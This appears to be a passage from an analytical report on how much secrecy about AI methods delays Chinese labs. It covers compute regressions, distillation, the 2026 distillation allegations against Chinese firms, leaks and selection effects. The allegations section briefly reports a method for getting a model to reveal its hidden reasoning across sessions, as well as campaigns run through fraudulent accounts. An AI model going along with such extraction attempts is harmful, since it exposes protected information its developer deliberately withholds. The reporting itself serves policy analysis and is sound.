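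Starting the comparison at Llama 2 70B inflates the role of compute, because GPT-4 was a better model and was already available in mid-2023. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but only about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and Mertens and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.5. Compute also explains much less of the variation across all 809 models, about 32%. Company effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the calculation includes.

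Company effects are a poor measure of secrets. They also reflect good data and the use of other models as teachers, so a company that distils a rival's model would appear to have more secrets. Alibaba and DeepSeek have positive effects although they describe many of their methods publicly. Each company's effect is also constant over time, so a technique that one company kept secret in 2023 and everyone used in 2025 would be split between the company, period and remainder terms. And if a secret technique allows a lab to train a very large model without the run failing, the regression attributes the result to compute.

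The estimates are least precise for the companies that withhold the most. OpenAI's effect is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the compute, but the standard error is 0.69. A rough 95% range runs from a fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates. They found similar results without those models, but a sample that excludes them contains little information about closed labs' secrets.

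Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was the most important method that any US lab withheld during the period. When the researchers included these models, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

The regression supports the view that labs need compute to stay at the frontier, but the results are also consistent with a secret technique that would cut the compute a follower needs by several times.

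### Why distillation copies a capability and not the method

In the usual form of distillation, a lab collects answers from one model (the teacher) and trains another (the student) to reduce

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the teacher's answer)

where P is the probability that the student model assigns to that token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22. Repeated over billions of tokens, the procedure makes the student write as the teacher does.

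The formula doesn't depend on how the teacher learned to answer. The teacher's developer may have spent a year finding the right rewards, training problems and settings, but a rival can reproduce some of the resulting skill without discovering any of them. The developer's own engineers can also train a student on the teacher's internal activations or its probabilities for every possible word, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, but outsiders usually have only the text.

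Buck and Anders note that open-weight developers probably relied substantially on distillation, so the capability gap understates how far their algorithms lag. A lab that relies on distillation needs a stronger teacher model to reach each new level of capability. It will also find it hard to overtake the teacher, because the teacher's answers demonstrate few skills beyond the teacher's own.

Distillation makes withholding a method look less effective than it is when lags are compared. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withheld the methods behind most of their recent models but sold the outputs, so a follower could often catch up sooner by training on those outputs, even without a paper.

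### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said it identified Moonshot partly because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

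Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers, from campaigns by seven labs since February. Alibaba's alone peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and Anthropic said Alibaba used the results in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies.

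Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic, like OpenAI, hides. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to write out the reasoning in full. On 30 September, OpenAI described a similar campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and linked a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

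| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
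| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot | Campaign to extract hidden reasoning, from early July |

The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not commented when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He correctly noted that the whole industry uses distillation, but this does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government had warned of countermeasures if the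 United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

The US government went further than the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms of running industrial-scale campaigns to distill US companies' models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of these firms' development strategy.

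Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They state that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs it collected between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that produced those outputs. R1 was released in January 2025, before every Claude model on the list, so those models could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became public 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one. When US officials first made claims of this kind in July, researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

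Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more cautious in April. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so closely. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner spoke before Anthropic published the much larger figures for the summer, but the number of exchanges shows only how much a lab collected and doesn't measure how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the disclosures as a whole.

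### How much time distillation saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. After training on R1's answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models matched the science scores of ordinary models trained with several times as much compute, and the mathematics scores of models trained with hundreds of times as much or more. The gains across a broad set of skills were smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat similar models while using a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had made other improvements too. Epoch AI guessed, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

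How much distillation helps depends on the skill and on the size of the student model. A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 94.3% on the MATH test, only three points below R1, but 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, nine points below. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning about school mathematics evidently transfers more easily than scientific knowledge. A threshold based on a mathematics test will therefore make a distilled model look closer to its teacher than it is.

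The amount of data is not the main constraint. Researchers have distilled R1 with about four billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion from Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, Alibaba collected more than a trillion. But Epoch AI points out that a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings. That training takes chips and engineers.

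If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a threefold saving in compute is equivalent to about a year of general progress (8 × log₂ 3 = 12.7 months). This probably overstates the time saved, because a lab can't start collecting the teacher model's outputs until that model goes on sale. Anthropic's paper *2028* gives a figure of the same order, estimating that closing both the distillation route and the loopholes in chip controls could extend the US lead from several months to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic sells the models being distilled and wants stricter rules, so its estimate may be high.

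So far, Chinese labs have matched withheld advances about as quickly whether or not the product was on sale from the start. Three of the dated withheld advances were (GPT-4, o1-preview and Veo 3), and Chinese labs matched them after a median of 6.9 months. For the three that were not available at first (Sora, o3 and the olympiad models), the median was 7.1 months. Three cases per group are too few to rule out a real difference, and OpenAI opened o3 to developers four months after showing it. But Kuaishou matched Sora and DeepSeek matched the olympiad result without general access to the originals, so distillation was not necessary for a quick match.

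Distillation may matter more from now on. The latest dated match in the table is from December 2025, while Anthropic's largest distillation figures are for May to July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview may become a useful test, because Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it or its successor, Mythos 5.

### Leaks, hiring and theft

A withheld method can still leak. A researcher may mention it at a party, or a hacker may steal a document. Toner told the Senate that an algorithmic secret often takes only a few sentences to explain and frequently leaves a company when an employee changes jobs. Leaks shorten the lags for withheld methods but not for published ones, which makes secrecy look less effective than it would be without leaks.

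Whether leaks bias the comparison depends on the question. A lab deciding whether to publish a paper should expect the usual leaks if it withholds it, so for that decision leaks are part of the effect of withholding. They are a confound only for someone who wants to know how long Chinese labs would take to match a technique that never leaked, such as a government considering much stricter security.

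Informal talk among US labs is common. Buck and Anders report that researchers at AI companies sometimes volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. They may have learned them through a leak or discovered them independently. But a technique can stay secret even when its developer thinks competitors know it. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about o1's method.

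Less of this talk may reach China. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. If knowledge circulates mainly among US companies, secrecy could explain part of the two to four months by which Chinese labs trailed other US followers, even though that part looks like an effect of compute.

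Toner listed three recent thefts. In 2023 a hacker stole information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's TPU chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner did not connect any of these thefts to a particular Chinese model, and one mainly concerned hardware. Spies try not to be noticed, so the known cases are a minimum.

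The only number available for the value of inside information is Buck's guess of 2.5 months, which concerns safety knowledge. It suggests that leaks could not shorten a lag by much. But Buck is an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to company staff all the time, so an engineer in Beijing without such contacts would gain more from working at OpenAI.

### What labs choose to withhold

US labs did not decide at random which methods to publish. Suppose a lab has two techniques. If it published both, rivals would match the easy one in four months and the hard one in 12. Keeping either one secret would add three months.

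| The lab's choice | Withheld lag | Published lag | Measured difference | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the hard technique | 12 + 3 = 15 months | 4 months | +11 months | +3 months |
| Withholds the easy technique | 4 + 3 = 7 months | 12 months | −5 months | +3 months |

A lab gains most from withholding its most valuable work, which is often also the most difficult and expensive. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview fit this pattern. This makes secrecy look more effective than it is, because such work would take longer to match even if it were published.

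But a lab also has more reason to hide a method that competitors could use immediately. o1 fits this pattern, because labs that already had a large base model could add reasoning for comparatively little money. Publishing a paper on a very expensive model, as GPT-3 was in 2020, gives away less because few readers can afford to repeat the work. If labs mostly hide what is easy to copy, the lags for withheld techniques will be short even when secrecy delays competitors considerably.

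The labs' own explanations don't show which pattern is more common. OpenAI cited competition for both GPT-4 and o1, though one was hard to match and the other easy. The RAND study found no strong link between a technique's value and how easy it is to protect, which also gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other. The direction of this bias is therefore unknown, and the example shows it could be larger than the effect itself.

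### Withholding grew as Chinese labs improved

The published advances in the table are mostly older than the withheld ones, and Chinese labs became faster at matching new techniques in between as they hired more people, built larger clusters and learned from earlier models. This makes secrecy look less effective than it is.

A small regression of the same type as the MIT study can separate the two trends:

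lag = a + b × withheld + c × start date in years

"Withheld" is 1 for a withheld advance and 0 for a published one, so b is how much longer the lag is for a withheld advance than for a published one that started at the same time. Fitting the model to the 12 dated cases gives an estimate of +4.8 months for b and −3.3 for c, which means that lags shortened by 3.3 months for each year that passed.

The withheld advances started 2.5 years later on average, which alone should have made their lags about eight months shorter. The lags were only 3.2 months shorter, and the regression attributes the remaining 4.8 months to withholding. In the equation at the start, timing contributes a bias of about −8 months, more than enough to hide a real effect.

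The result does not depend on the longest lag, since b is 4.4 months without GPT-3. It is 4.7 months if the 128,000-token window counts as withheld. But the 95% range for the main estimate runs from about −4 to +13 months, so the data are compatible with no effect. The calculation also assumes that lags shortened at the same steady rate for both kinds of advance, although only two published cases come from after 2021. And b includes every other difference between the groups, such as the high compute needs of GPT-4 and o3. Subtracting two to four months for compute would leave one to three months.

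### When followers are not trying to catch up

A lag can also be long because Chinese labs weren't trying to match a technique quickly. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may have different goals from US ones. Some may prefer to build a cheap model that is nearly as good as an expensive frontier model, and Chinese models are among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

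Low priority at Chinese labs mostly affects the published advances in the table, such as mixture-of-experts and GPT-3. The labs' lack of interest in English-language tests probably explains some of the 15 months between the first Chinese model larger than GPT-3 and the first to beat it on MMLU.

Publication can remove rivals' reason to catch up. Baidu could use the original AlphaFold 2 during the 12 months it took to build its own version, seven months longer than DP Technology took. An open release can therefore lengthen the measured lag even though rivals have the capability from the first day. Because the lag for an open method is partly a choice, comparing lags makes secrecy look less effective than it is.

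### Direction and size of each confound

The sizes in the table are rough, and adding them up would count some effects twice. Low priority in 2020 and 2021 is one reason lags were longer then, so the row on timing already includes some of its effect.

| Confound | Effect on the lags | Makes secrecy look | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage | Lengthens lags for expensive advances, most of them withheld | More effective | Two to four months for GPT-4, the full o1 and o3; little for AlphaFold 3 and the olympiad |
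| Distillation | Shortens lags for withheld methods whose outputs are on sale | Less effective | Up to a year in theory; no visible difference in the dated cases |
| Leaks, hiring and theft | Shortens lags for withheld methods | Less effective | Perhaps a few months; the only estimate concerns safety knowledge |
| Labs withhold their most valuable or difficult work | Lengthens withheld lags | More effective | Unknown, possibly larger than the effect of secrecy |
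| Labs withhold what is easiest to copy | Shortens withheld lags | Less effective | Unknown, possibly larger than the effect of secrecy |
| Withholding grew as Chinese labs improved | Makes published lags longer, because they are older | Less effective | About eight months |
| Followers' priorities | Lengthens lags for published methods | Less effective | Up to seven months for AlphaFold 2 and 15 for GPT-3 |
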